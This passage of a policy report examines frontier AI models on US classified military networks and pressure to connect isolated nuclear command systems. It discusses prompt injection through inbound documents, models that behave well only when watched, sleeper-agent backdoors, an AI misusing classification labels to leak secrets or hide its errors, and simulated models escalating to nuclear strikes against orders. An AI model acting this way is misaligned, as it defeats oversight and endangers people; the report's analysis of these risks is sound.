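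Both accounts could be partly true if most of Maven had switched while some units or tools had not. Michael had a reason to describe the change as quick and painless, and he gave the 90 percent figure as a spoken estimate and did not say what it was 90 percent of. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous. Claude was probably still used for some classified work until about the end of September, and the Pentagon's statement is the only evidence that this use has now ended completely.

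Michael also said that Maven users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude, and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, faster than either. Even if the comparison is unreliable, it implies that ChatGPT and Grok were both working in Maven by September 2026. They were very probably on classified networks, because he was answering questions about the classified migration.

### The agreements of May 2026

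On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks, at IL6 and IL7, and added an eighth a few hours later. The eight are OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Reflection, Nvidia, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle.

DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* quotes Michael describing Microsoft and AWS as infrastructure companies, so the eight agreements do not mean eight new models. He also distinguished proprietary models from open-source ones, and called the open-source models a new effort. Open models raise a separate question about supervision, because the military could run and alter one without its developer.

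Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, some companies had contracts and others were still settling the details of their agreements. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available. DefenseScoop asked whether all eight companies had authorisation to operate on classified networks and got no answer.

Nearly five months later, officials still described wide access as a future step. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said on 22 September that the department was "going to proliferate frontier models" to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programmes, which protect especially sensitive secrets. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) also reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department lacked the computing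 capacity to put AI into everything. A classified network cannot use extra processors from the public cloud when demand rises, so a shortage could slow adoption there more than elsewhere.

As of early November 2026, language models were in use on classified networks through Maven, and probably through less public programmes. Breaking Defense mentions reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced that ordinary staff can use frontier models on SIPRNet or JWICS, as they can on the unclassified network.

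### GenAI.mil and its agents

The Pentagon's largest AI usage figures come from GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026, also at IL5. Mazol said in September that 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reports that officials have said since the spring that they want to extend it to IL6 and IL7. Until they do, the figures cover only use on a network with gateways to the internet.

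When it announced the May agreements, the Pentagon claimed that staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on GenAI.mil in five months. Yet in September an official with access to the portal told Vincent, "I can't build agents."

They were almost certainly using the word "agent" differently. In March Google added Agent Designer to the portal, a tool that lets users create a custom assistant by describing what they want in ordinary language. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), Google's introduction to the tool, gives examples such as drafting award nominations and breaking a project into a checklist. The official, by contrast, complained that GenAI.mil had no API, the connection through which one program can use another, and that it could not work inside an e-mail inbox. Without such connections, an assistant can draft a reply, but a person has to copy it into an e-mail and send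 it.

The early usage figures also suggest that most of these agents were rarely used. By mid-April users had built more than 103,000 agents and run them 1.1 million times, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). That is about 11 uses per agent. Since a few popular agents account for thousands of uses, many others must have been used only once or twice. The official count at least doubled in the two weeks before the May announcement, either because of rapid growth or because the Pentagon had changed how it counted.

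Some military teams can build more useful agents. Captain Ryan Hetrick leads a task force that visits units and builds tools for them on GenAI.mil, Maven and another data platform. He said in November that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk. He did not describe the agent's permissions. Specialists are building on Maven as well as on the unclassified portal, so the official's complaint may not apply to the whole department.

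### What an installed model can reach

A model in Maven can draw on intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. Officials say the system processes about six million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and more than 100,000 people use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is about 60 pages a day for each user, more than most could check alongside their other work, so people must take much of the software's reading on trust.

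A model can read all this without being able to act on it. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American shortly after the ban on Anthropic that Claude sat "on top" of existing software, in tightly controlled places, and worked more like a chatbot than an agent. She said it had no connection to "effectors", the military's term for weapons and other things that act on the world. Her description is the clearest public account of the limits on a frontier model in a classified system, but it applies to Claude in early 2026. Nobody has published an equally specific account of ChatGPT or Grok in Maven.

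There is no public evidence of a direct link between a frontier model on a classified network and a weapon. In the documented process, a model helps to identify a target, an analyst or officer accepts it, and a commander orders a strike. Terrill reports officials' claim that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every three minutes. Planners had probably prepared many of those targets beforehand, and teams can work in parallel, so the rate does not show how long anyone spent on each one. But at that speed, a commander would have little chance to check the original images whenever a recommendation looked doubtful.

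Defence contractors may bring frontier models closer to weapons. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes contractors that build software to assign tasks to drones automatically and to propose step-by-step plans for attacking a target. Several have partnered with frontier developers, including Anduril with OpenAI and Lockheed Martin with Meta. These partnerships do not show what a particular model can control, or on which network.

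### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI seems to have published more about its classified work than the other companies in the May agreements. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deal the company reached in late February. Under the deal, OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, never on "edge devices", which are computers on or near a vehicle or weapon. OpenAI keeps control of its safety software, including classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, and does not supply versions without safety training. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop".

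OpenAI lists three uses it will not permit: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It says that running its models only in the cloud makes directing autonomous weapons impossible, because a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That claim is too strong. A weapon that had to keep working when an enemy jammed its radio would need its own model, but pilots already fly armed drones over a data link, and software in a data centre could in principle send commands over the same kind of link. The contract and the lack of a connection prevent this, but people could change both.

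The contract is also narrower than the list, because it bars the Pentagon from using the AI to independently direct autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed it, so the Pentagon could not loosen the terms by rewriting its own policy. The clause does not stop the Pentagon from having a model recommend targets to a person.

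These terms mostly protect against misuse by the customer. The useful safeguards against a misaligned model are the classifiers and the cleared researchers, who might notice the model behaving strangely unprompted. OpenAI doesn't say how many researchers there are, what records they can read, or whether they can stop the model themselves. OpenAI wrote this account of the terms while it was being criticized for taking the deal. The deal does not cover intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which would need a separate agreement. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer, but for the eight companies in May, the Pentagon used the looser phrase "lawful operational use".

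### Army Cyber Command's agents

Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of enemies, is moving beyond chatbots to AI agents. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to build agents for particular jobs, beginning with data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October it had planned a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, which would hunt for intruders. This work is separate from ECHOTRIBBLE, the command's project for agents that would work inside enemy networks.

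The agents began in a sandbox, an enclosed test system, and some have since moved to the Army's part of the Department of Defense Information Network. That network has classified and unclassified parts, so it is unclear whether any agent works on SIPRNet. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", according to The Vanguard USA. He credited a "tight framework" in which each agent, like a new recruit, is allowed to do very little at first. People check the agents' work every day and retrain them when necessary.

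Eubank's statement is good news, but it comes from the officer responsible for the agents, covers about six months, and leaves "strayed" undefined. It also describes agents with few permissions under close watch, and the command intends to relax both conditions. Eubank said his staff were asking how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", and that they decide daily and weekly what agents may do alone. Reducing them gradually is a sensible way to catch ordinary mistakes, since an agent that makes them will probably make some early on. It is less useful against an agent that behaves well because it can tell that people are watching, as some of Anthropic's models seem to have done in tests.

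The next stage would give agents power to change a network. Under Project Griffin, the Army was due to award two contracts in October, chosen from 108 submissions, for agents that respond to intruders within limits set by a human operator. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the first awards concern action rather than detection. An agent that can shut out an intruder presumably must be able to block accounts or disconnect machines, and it could do the same to legitimate users. Eubank said the Army was still deciding which actions to allow, and wondered whether "we as humans" were ready to let an agent act.

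### What isolation does once the AI is inside

Isolation makes it harder for an installed model to send data out. If WIRED's disputed account is right, the Accenture contractor's Claude agent could send data to an outside website because NIPRNet connects to the internet. IBTimes UK reported that a US standards agency had already flagged that website as high-risk, because a flaw in the site could let attackers slip instructions to an AI coding agent. On SIPRNet, a model normally could not upload data to a public website or receive instructions from one.

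A classified network's isolation protects small secrets less well than large files. A frontier model's files would be hard to copy out unnoticed, but a password or a summary of a war plan fits in a sentence and could leave in a document that a reviewer had approved for release.

An air gap confines only the copy of the model installed behind it. The developer keeps its own copy, and millions of people may be using a closely related model on the internet. Containing the installed copy still matters, because it has processed secrets and its operators can switch it off. But if the original training left a hidden fault in the model, both copies probably have it. Isolation would stop the copies from exchanging messages, but they might still act alike because they learned from the same data. No published experiment seems to have tested this on separated networks.

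Inbound contact is harder to block than outbound contact, because the model is used to read material from outside. Captured documents, foreign news and intercepted messages reach classified networks through approved routes, and an enemy who expected a language model to read them could hide instructions in the text. The guards that filter data at the boundary would probably let through an instruction written as an ordinary sentence. There is no public case of this happening on a classified network.

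The same boundary also separates the model from its developer, who knows it best. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can look for odd behaviour across many customers, update its safety software and withdraw a faulty version within hours. To do this on a classified network, it needs cleared staff, approved accounts and a permitted way to move updates in and reports out. OpenAI tries to keep this kind of supervision through its terms, but it doesn't explain how its classifiers get updates or where their warnings go.

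On 27 October 2026 Michael ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks, which may take until late 2027. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* lists among the study's subjects how suppliers get network access and accounts, how they reach customers' data, and how the department should manage AI models. The order suggests that the Pentagon had no common answer on supplier access about two years after Claude arrived. It does not prove that developers lack access now, and arrangements may differ between companies.

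Claude's removal is the best available evidence on how quickly the military can replace a model it no longer trusts. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. Kahn disagreed that the process around the swap was simple, saying that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". The Pentagon took just over seven months to remove Claude, more than a month past its own deadline.

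Isolation was only one cause of that delay, and perhaps not the main one. The country was at war, users had built their routines around Claude, and at first no other model was ready to replace it. In an emergency, the Pentagon could presumably turn a model off much faster and accept the disruption. The case mainly shows that suspicion alone may not be enough to remove a model quickly once it is part of daily work. The wait for a replacement also includes authorisation, which Stanley said can take up to 18 months for a new system and which the Pentagon is trying to speed up.

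Classified networks also limit outside testing. Bodies such as AISI can test a commercial model before or after release, but the installed version may have different instructions, tools and data, and testers without clearance cannot see how it behaves with them. No independent test of a frontier model operating inside a classified network appears to have been published. Classified tests may exist and could be thorough, but outsiders cannot judge them.

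This makes the military's own monitoring more important, but the evidence about it is mixed. An isolated network has fewer exits to watch than an open one, and its owner can record everything a model reads and writes, but may not do so. GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and reported in October 2026 that three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office that helps teach the department's guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and they did not necessarily involve frontier models. Even so, the uncertainty about monitoring is a concern because the systems include automatic target recognition.

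### The case for adoption and the problem of verification

Pentagon officials mostly defend rapid adoption as the less dangerous choice. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, told a conference in the spring that the United States was in a race and could not take five to ten years to bring in each new technology. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argued that attackers will use AI whatever rules the Army adopts, and that people may be too slow to respond if thousands of automated attacks arrive at once. That is a strong reason to use AI in network defence, but a weaker one to hurry it into work where the enemy's speed matters less, such as choosing targets before a war.

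Installing these models also has simpler benefits. Stanley said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. Kahn, who warns about the risks, called the wider use of commercial models "long overdue" because so much of the Pentagon's work consists of forms, briefings and talking points. Michael argues for having several suppliers so that the military does not depend on any one company's technology or goodwill. Several models could also be used to check one another, which CNAS recommended for a different reason, though this would work poorly if they all had the same fault from training on similar data.

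When Breaking Defense asked about agents that go wrong, a Pentagon official cited GenAI.mil's IL5 authorisation as proof of "rigorous security controls". But an Impact Level concerns how well a system protects information, and a model that leaks nothing can still give bad advice or delete the wrong file. Breaking Defense mentions a reported case at Amazon in which an agent called Kiro, asked to improve a piece of software, deleted it and started again, causing a 13-hour outage. The official case is stronger where it rests on tests of behaviour. Robert Malpass of the Pentagon's AI office praised a team that evaluates the safety and reliability of AI in the department's work, but the results of those evaluations are not public.

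Critics reply that nobody yet knows how to prove what a model will do. Help Net Security compares the problem with Cold War arms control. Two Soviet missiles, one of them banned, had identical first stages, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. A model's files contain no such signal, so researchers can read every number in them and still not know whether the model would escalate a conflict or disobey an order.

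The comparison with an arms inspector makes the Pentagon's position look somewhat worse than it is. An inspector depends on what a rival allows, whereas a model's owner can test the model at will, record its work and restrict its tools. But a model can pass its tests and still misbehave in use, as with Anthropic's sleeper agents.

Simulated crises give some reason for concern. In one experiment that Help Net Security describes, researchers put five models, including GPT-4, in the role of national decision-makers. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally did so violently or with nuclear weapons. In a later study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These were text games with models that are now old, in a role that no government is known to have given an AI. They show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in a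 system like Maven, where a model summarises reports and a person decides.

That person is the main safeguard in nearly every account of the military's classified AI, and changing models may temporarily weaken it. Kahn expects users who spent months learning Claude's typical errors to keep looking for them, while its replacements make different ones.

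## Why isolated military systems are being connected

Isolation protects a military network but makes it slow, hard to repair and less useful to its users. The Pentagon long accepted those drawbacks for its most important systems. It now wants many of them to exchange more data, partly because AI tools are most useful when they can read from several systems at once. The change includes nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), although some NC3 modernisation adds new equipment without new connections.

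### Five pressures to connect

Commanders want to make decisions faster. In November 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said he might need "a couple of hours" to tell the president how to carry out a particular action, and he hoped AI would let him offer options within minutes, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). He had in mind tasks such as processing intelligence and checking the status of his forces, which software can do quickly only if it can read the systems that hold the information. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* reports that in August 2026 Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, warned that adversaries may use AI to speed up cyberattacks and targeting, which would leave less time to decide.

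People disagree more about whether AI should help to judge an incoming attack. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports a public debate between Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, and Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that set its policies on autonomy in weapons. Mineiro argued that the sooner computers can identify a missile and work out its path, the more time the president has to think. Scharre replied that nobody has data from a nuclear war to train such a system on. He warned that it might work well enough in peacetime that operators stopped checking it, then fail in the first real crisis. His claim that AI systems are "terrible at adapting to novelty" now looks too strong, since in AISI's tests models worked out how to attack unfamiliar networks. But those models could use trial and error, which isn't possible with a nuclear war.

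The armed services also want to share data with one another and with allies. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's plan to link sensors, weapons and command posts on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how this could change missile defence by letting a ship fire at a missile its own radar could not see, using tracking data from a radar elsewhere. The United States already has suitable radars in Japan, South Korea and Israel, but they share data through carefully managed links. In the planned system, AI would decide from moment to moment which sensor tracked which missile, regardless of who owned the sensor.

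The need for software updates puts steady pressure on militaries to connect isolated systems. The aircraft that serve as flying command posts for nuclear war are protected against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, but Hays points out that they also need constant upgrades to their software, encryption and network defences. An isolated system can be updated from a disc, but someone has to fetch, check and install the update at every site, so a network connection becomes more attractive as updates become more frequent.

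The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System uses cloud computing, which pools data and processors that used to sit in separate places, to shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it. The Air Force has not formally brought that system into nuclear operations. In War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear warheads, describes a plan to link the supercomputers of the laboratories that design them and run AI on classified data to improve designs and speed up production. An intruder at one laboratory, or a misbehaving model installed there, could use these links to reach the others, even though the links do not connect the laboratories to the internet.

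AI tools add to the demand for data. Maintenance information for the Minuteman III, the American land-based nuclear missile, is spread over 60 disconnected systems, and the Air Force wants a single AI interface for it, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help*. The missiles' age adds to the need for this help, since some may stay in service until they are 66 or even 80 years old. The interface could use copies of the data without a live link to the original systems, and reading maintenance records would not let anyone control a missile. But the interface would put in one place information that an intruder now has to gather from dozens of systems.

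### From floppy disks to a new command system

The most famous piece of old nuclear equipment is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), a computer system for receiving nuclear orders. It ran on an IBM computer from the 1970s and used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye* cites a government audit that found spare parts hard to obtain because they were obsolete. Neglect partly explains why such equipment lasted so long, but people who have worked in nuclear command say much of it also stayed low-tech to keep vital systems off larger networks, according to Vox's *When it comes to nukes and AI*.

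In 2019 the Air Force replaced the floppy disks with what it called a "highly secure solid-state digital storage solution", but it did not put SACCS on the internet. The Washington Times (2019) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron ran the system: "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." Computers use IP addresses, which are numbers, to find one another on the internet and similar networks, so not having one protects SACCS from ordinary internet traffic. But Rossi's claim is too strong, because Stuxnet reached the controllers at Natanz even though they were not on the internet either.

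SACCS shows why modernising a system is different from connecting it. Digitising replaces analogue equipment or paper with computers and software, while connecting gives data a path to another system. Neither requires the other, since an analogue telephone line can link two systems and a laptop can sit unconnected in a safe. Much of the public discussion treats the two as the same, which makes new equipment sound more exposed than it may be.

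Digitising also has risks, however. New software has suppliers, needs updates and can carry hidden code past an air gap, as BASIC argued about British submarines. Digitising a system also makes it easier to connect later. Engineers must build an interface to link an analogue radio to a modern network, but they may need only a cable and permission to link two digital systems.

Replacing the old equipment will be expensive. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated that current plans for command, control, communications and early warning would cost $79 billion between 2025 and 2034, about 8 percent of the $946 billion total for nuclear forces. The $79 billion covers satellites, aircraft and radars as well as networks, so it does not show how much the Pentagon will spend on connecting systems.

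New communications satellites, designed to leave room for AI, are due to take over by the 2030s. A new ground system called FORGE will process data from the next missile-warning satellites and do more of the work of connecting networks. E-4C aircraft will replace the ageing E-4B command posts. Hays notes that modernisation has shifted from individual platforms to one integrated end-to-end system. The Congressional Research Service (2025) points out that the armed forces have to keep the old equipment running while they develop and deploy the new. Equipment from different eras will therefore have to exchange messages for years.

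### What officers want from AI

In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated in how they detect and track possible launches, and expects AI to change how they process, verify and present the information. At a 2025 Air Force conference that TWZ attended, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force proposed using AI more broadly, to predict when equipment would need maintenance and to spot trends in cyber threats. These uses are fairly modest and close to the ones Lin considers least risky.

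Major General Ty Neuman, who led planning at the command that runs the Air Force's nuclear missiles and bombers, suggested using AI to find the fastest and most secure path for a launch order from the president to the crews. He said a human operator could not do this because signals would be going "in 100 different directions" and some of the paths might be compromised.

His reasoning is sound, but the proposal would undo some of the protection that NC3 gets from being a patchwork. A program that compares every path needs some link to each one to know its condition, which creates a common point that the old system didn't have. An AI that picked a single route could stop an order by choosing badly, while one that added another channel to the several that already carry each order would do little harm. Hays rates automated routing as a medium risk because it could bypass key decision-makers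 or cut off a command post by accident.

One contract shows that AI agents are getting closer to nuclear command. In February 2026 Scale AI won a contract worth about $32 million for "agentic" AI for the E-4C, the future flying command post meant to let national leaders command nuclear forces after ground centres have stopped working. Interia's *AI na pokładzie samolotu dnia zagłady*, a Polish news report, says the Air Force added about $12 million in October. The Air Force has not disclosed what the agents will do, or whether they will run on the aircraft or on the ground. They may only sort messages for the staff, but even that would affect what the leaders see.

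### The new weak points

Hays, a former space policy adviser at the Pentagon, supports modernisation but expects it to create several weaknesses. One is the interface that translates between old analogue systems and new digital components. The analogue systems are immune to some modern attacks, but the interface can be vulnerable to malware, forged signals or a flood of traffic.

The main missile-warning satellites have passed the Pentagon's strict certification for nuclear command equipment, which is meant to show that the equipment will do exactly what it should even during an attack. But these satellites are few and expensive, and General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called them "big, fat, juicy targets". The Pentagon is therefore adding many smaller satellites, some of which may contribute to nuclear warning without certification. A larger fleet is harder to destroy,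 which is a strong reason to build one. But commanders would then have to decide how far to trust readings from equipment that nobody has tested to the nuclear standard, perhaps after an AI has combined those readings with certified ones.

Shared use and allied data create further connections. The military's most protected communications satellites are certified for nuclear use but mostly carry conventional traffic. Allied radars would bring in data from networks that the United States does not run, where an enemy might tamper with it. An AI that combines the feeds could spread one false reading to everyone who relies on the combined picture. An attacker can also target the AI itself by slipping false examples into its training data or feeding it inputs designed to mislead it.

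Hays recommends developing AI planning tools for nuclear forces alongside CJADC2, so that they work together. This is hard to reconcile with his warnings about entangled systems, unless the links are limited and the nuclear side can work without them. He asks for something similar when he says that one part's failure must not bring down the rest. Most of his case rests on how the systems are designed, with little evidence from actual intrusions, but it is still a good guide to where an intruder might look.

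NC3 equipment stays in service for decades, and he also thinks the new systems may well be operating after AI has far surpassed human abilities. He calls today's arrangements "wholly unprepared" for that, though he does not predict when it might happen. The old system's long life is a reason to take the point seriously, because a connection that looks safe against the attackers of 2026 may still be in use in 2050.

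### AI and classification labels

A Pentagon pilot programme could affect the isolation of military systems without adding physical connections between them. On 5 October 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered a small-scale trial of AI tools that help decide how information should be classified. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for wrong classifications and for "trapping vital data in stovepipes", meaning separate systems that do not share data. The tools come from the Air Force and are called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). According to ExecutiveGov, the secretary of the Air Force has 180 days, until early April 2027, to begin the trial, and the under secretary for intelligence and security will oversee it.

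If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all original classification decisions. These decisions set how secret a new kind of information is, and everyone who later writes about the subject has to follow them. Hundreds of officials currently have the authority to make them. Feinberg's phrase could mean that an AI would propose or make the decisions, or only that they would all be listed in one database. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models it would use.

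The pilot affects isolation because a classification label determines which networks data may enter. If an AI marks a Secret plan as unclassified, an officer can move it from SIPRNet to NIPRNet without breaking any rule. The guard between the two networks might still catch a forbidden word, but its label check would rely on the wrong label. A misaligned AI that chose labels could let secrets out this way, or could classify evidence of its own mistakes so highly that few people were allowed to read it.

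Even a small error rate could matter at this scale. The Air Force has said that the department has a backlog of about 140 million pages on paper. If the tools labelled all of them and set the label too low on one page in 10,000, a rate used here only as an illustration, they would expose 14,000 pages. The human process has a high error rate too.

Josh Wallin, a defence researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling and that most of the information is probably not very sensitive. But automation could also make mistakes faster, and allies with weak security might receive secrets by accident. An enemy could piece a secret together from many individually harmless releases. Even so, if officials have marked a great deal of ordinary information as Secret, correcting the labels would help isolation, because staff could use that information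 on open networks and less would have to cross the boundary.

### The security costs of isolation

Supporters of connecting these systems cite security as well as practicality, because an isolated system can be hard to monitor. The military learned this during the Agent.btz infection, when it could not say how many computers it had. A central team that can see every machine can spot an unusual program on one and look for it on the rest. Without remote monitoring, a machine may stay infected until someone checks it in person.

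Slow patching is becoming more dangerous because attackers are improving. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete would grow almost sixfold in a year. An isolated system that waited a year for a patch would face much more capable attackers by the end of the wait.

When isolation stops people from doing their work, it also encourages them to find a way round it. Breaking Defense describes military operations centres where staff type information in by hand or read it out over secure telephones. Retyping keeps malware out but takes time and causes mistakes, so staff may be tempted to use a thumb drive instead. A thumb drive carried Agent.btz into the classified networks, though no public account says whether its owner had tried an approved route first. An inspected transfer service is safer than a thumb drive.

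In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) make a broader case against relying on old defences. They write that even a modest change to a warhead typically takes a decade, and that AI might find weaknesses much faster. They warn that a rogue AI "might be impossible to deter or threaten", but they also urge the government to bring frontier models into national security work, because it cannot otherwise learn what such models could discover. These positions are compatible, since a laboratory can study a model on machines with no link to any command system. Their argument therefore supports putting AI on some classified computers but gives little reason to connect weapons to those computers.

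The case for connection is strongest for large networks such as SIPRNet, which have thousands of users and run commercial software that needs frequent patches. It is much weaker for a system like SACCS, which does one job with short, rigid messages. Connecting a system also does not guarantee that anyone will fix its flaws, as GAO's findings on weapons showed.

### What limits connection

Some data can leave an isolated system without opening a way in. A missile-warning radar could send its readings to conventional forces through an outward-pointing data diode, and maintenance records could leave a missile base that way too. But one-way transfer would provide only some of what the officers want. Neuman's message routing would need traffic in both directions, and so would remote updates whose success has to be confirmed.

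Separate backups limit the damage when a connection fails. If the ground centres stop working, aircraft can still relay orders to submarines and launch land-based missiles. To keep that capability, Congress used the 2026 defence policy law to withhold part of the Air Force's operating money until the service explains how it will maintain an airborne command post, according to Interia. Putting similar AI agents in the ground centres and the aircraft would weaken this backup, because the agents could share a flaw.

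After false alarms in 1979 and 1980, the second caused by a faulty computer chip, the Pentagon called for warnings to come from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. Hays warns that hurried automation could bypass the second source. He would put resilience ahead of speed, and cites the cruiser USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner as an example of what happens when people have too little time to think.

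Laws and official statements mostly concern who makes the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress stated in a fiscal year 2025 law that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checking orders and requiring "positive human actions" to carry them out. Cotton promised Congress a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these commitments prevents the Pentagon from connecting systems, since it could link every sensor to one AI and still leave the final choice to the president.

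Many officers also dislike the idea of a machine in charge. Cotton said his headquarters would never have a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*. Neuman wanted a human in the loop because corrupted data would corrupt whatever the AI produced. He did not explain how that person would notice the corruption on a network he called too complicated for a human operator to follow. Rossi was defending the separation itself when he praised SACCS, while the others opposed automated launch but wanted more data and faster links.

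### Russia and China

The evidence on Russia and China is too thin to show whether either country is connecting its isolated systems. Hays says the United States must expect both to put increasingly sophisticated AI into their nuclear command systems, but this is a forecast and doesn't describe systems already in service. Generous and colleagues claim that Chinese AI companies already work closely with the Chinese armed forces, but they give this only one sentence in a paper urging American companies to do the same. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that China is connecting isolated systems, because a company can supply a model to a sealed network as easily as to an open one.

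Xi's agreement with Biden is better evidence of what China is willing to say than of how its networks are built. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system shows that Moscow once accepted a good deal of automation in retaliation, but it is little evidence of how Russian networks work today. American officials who argue that rivals' progress forces the United States to connect its own systems may have seen classified intelligence that supports them. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but it affects how fast the United States connects those systems whether or not it is true.
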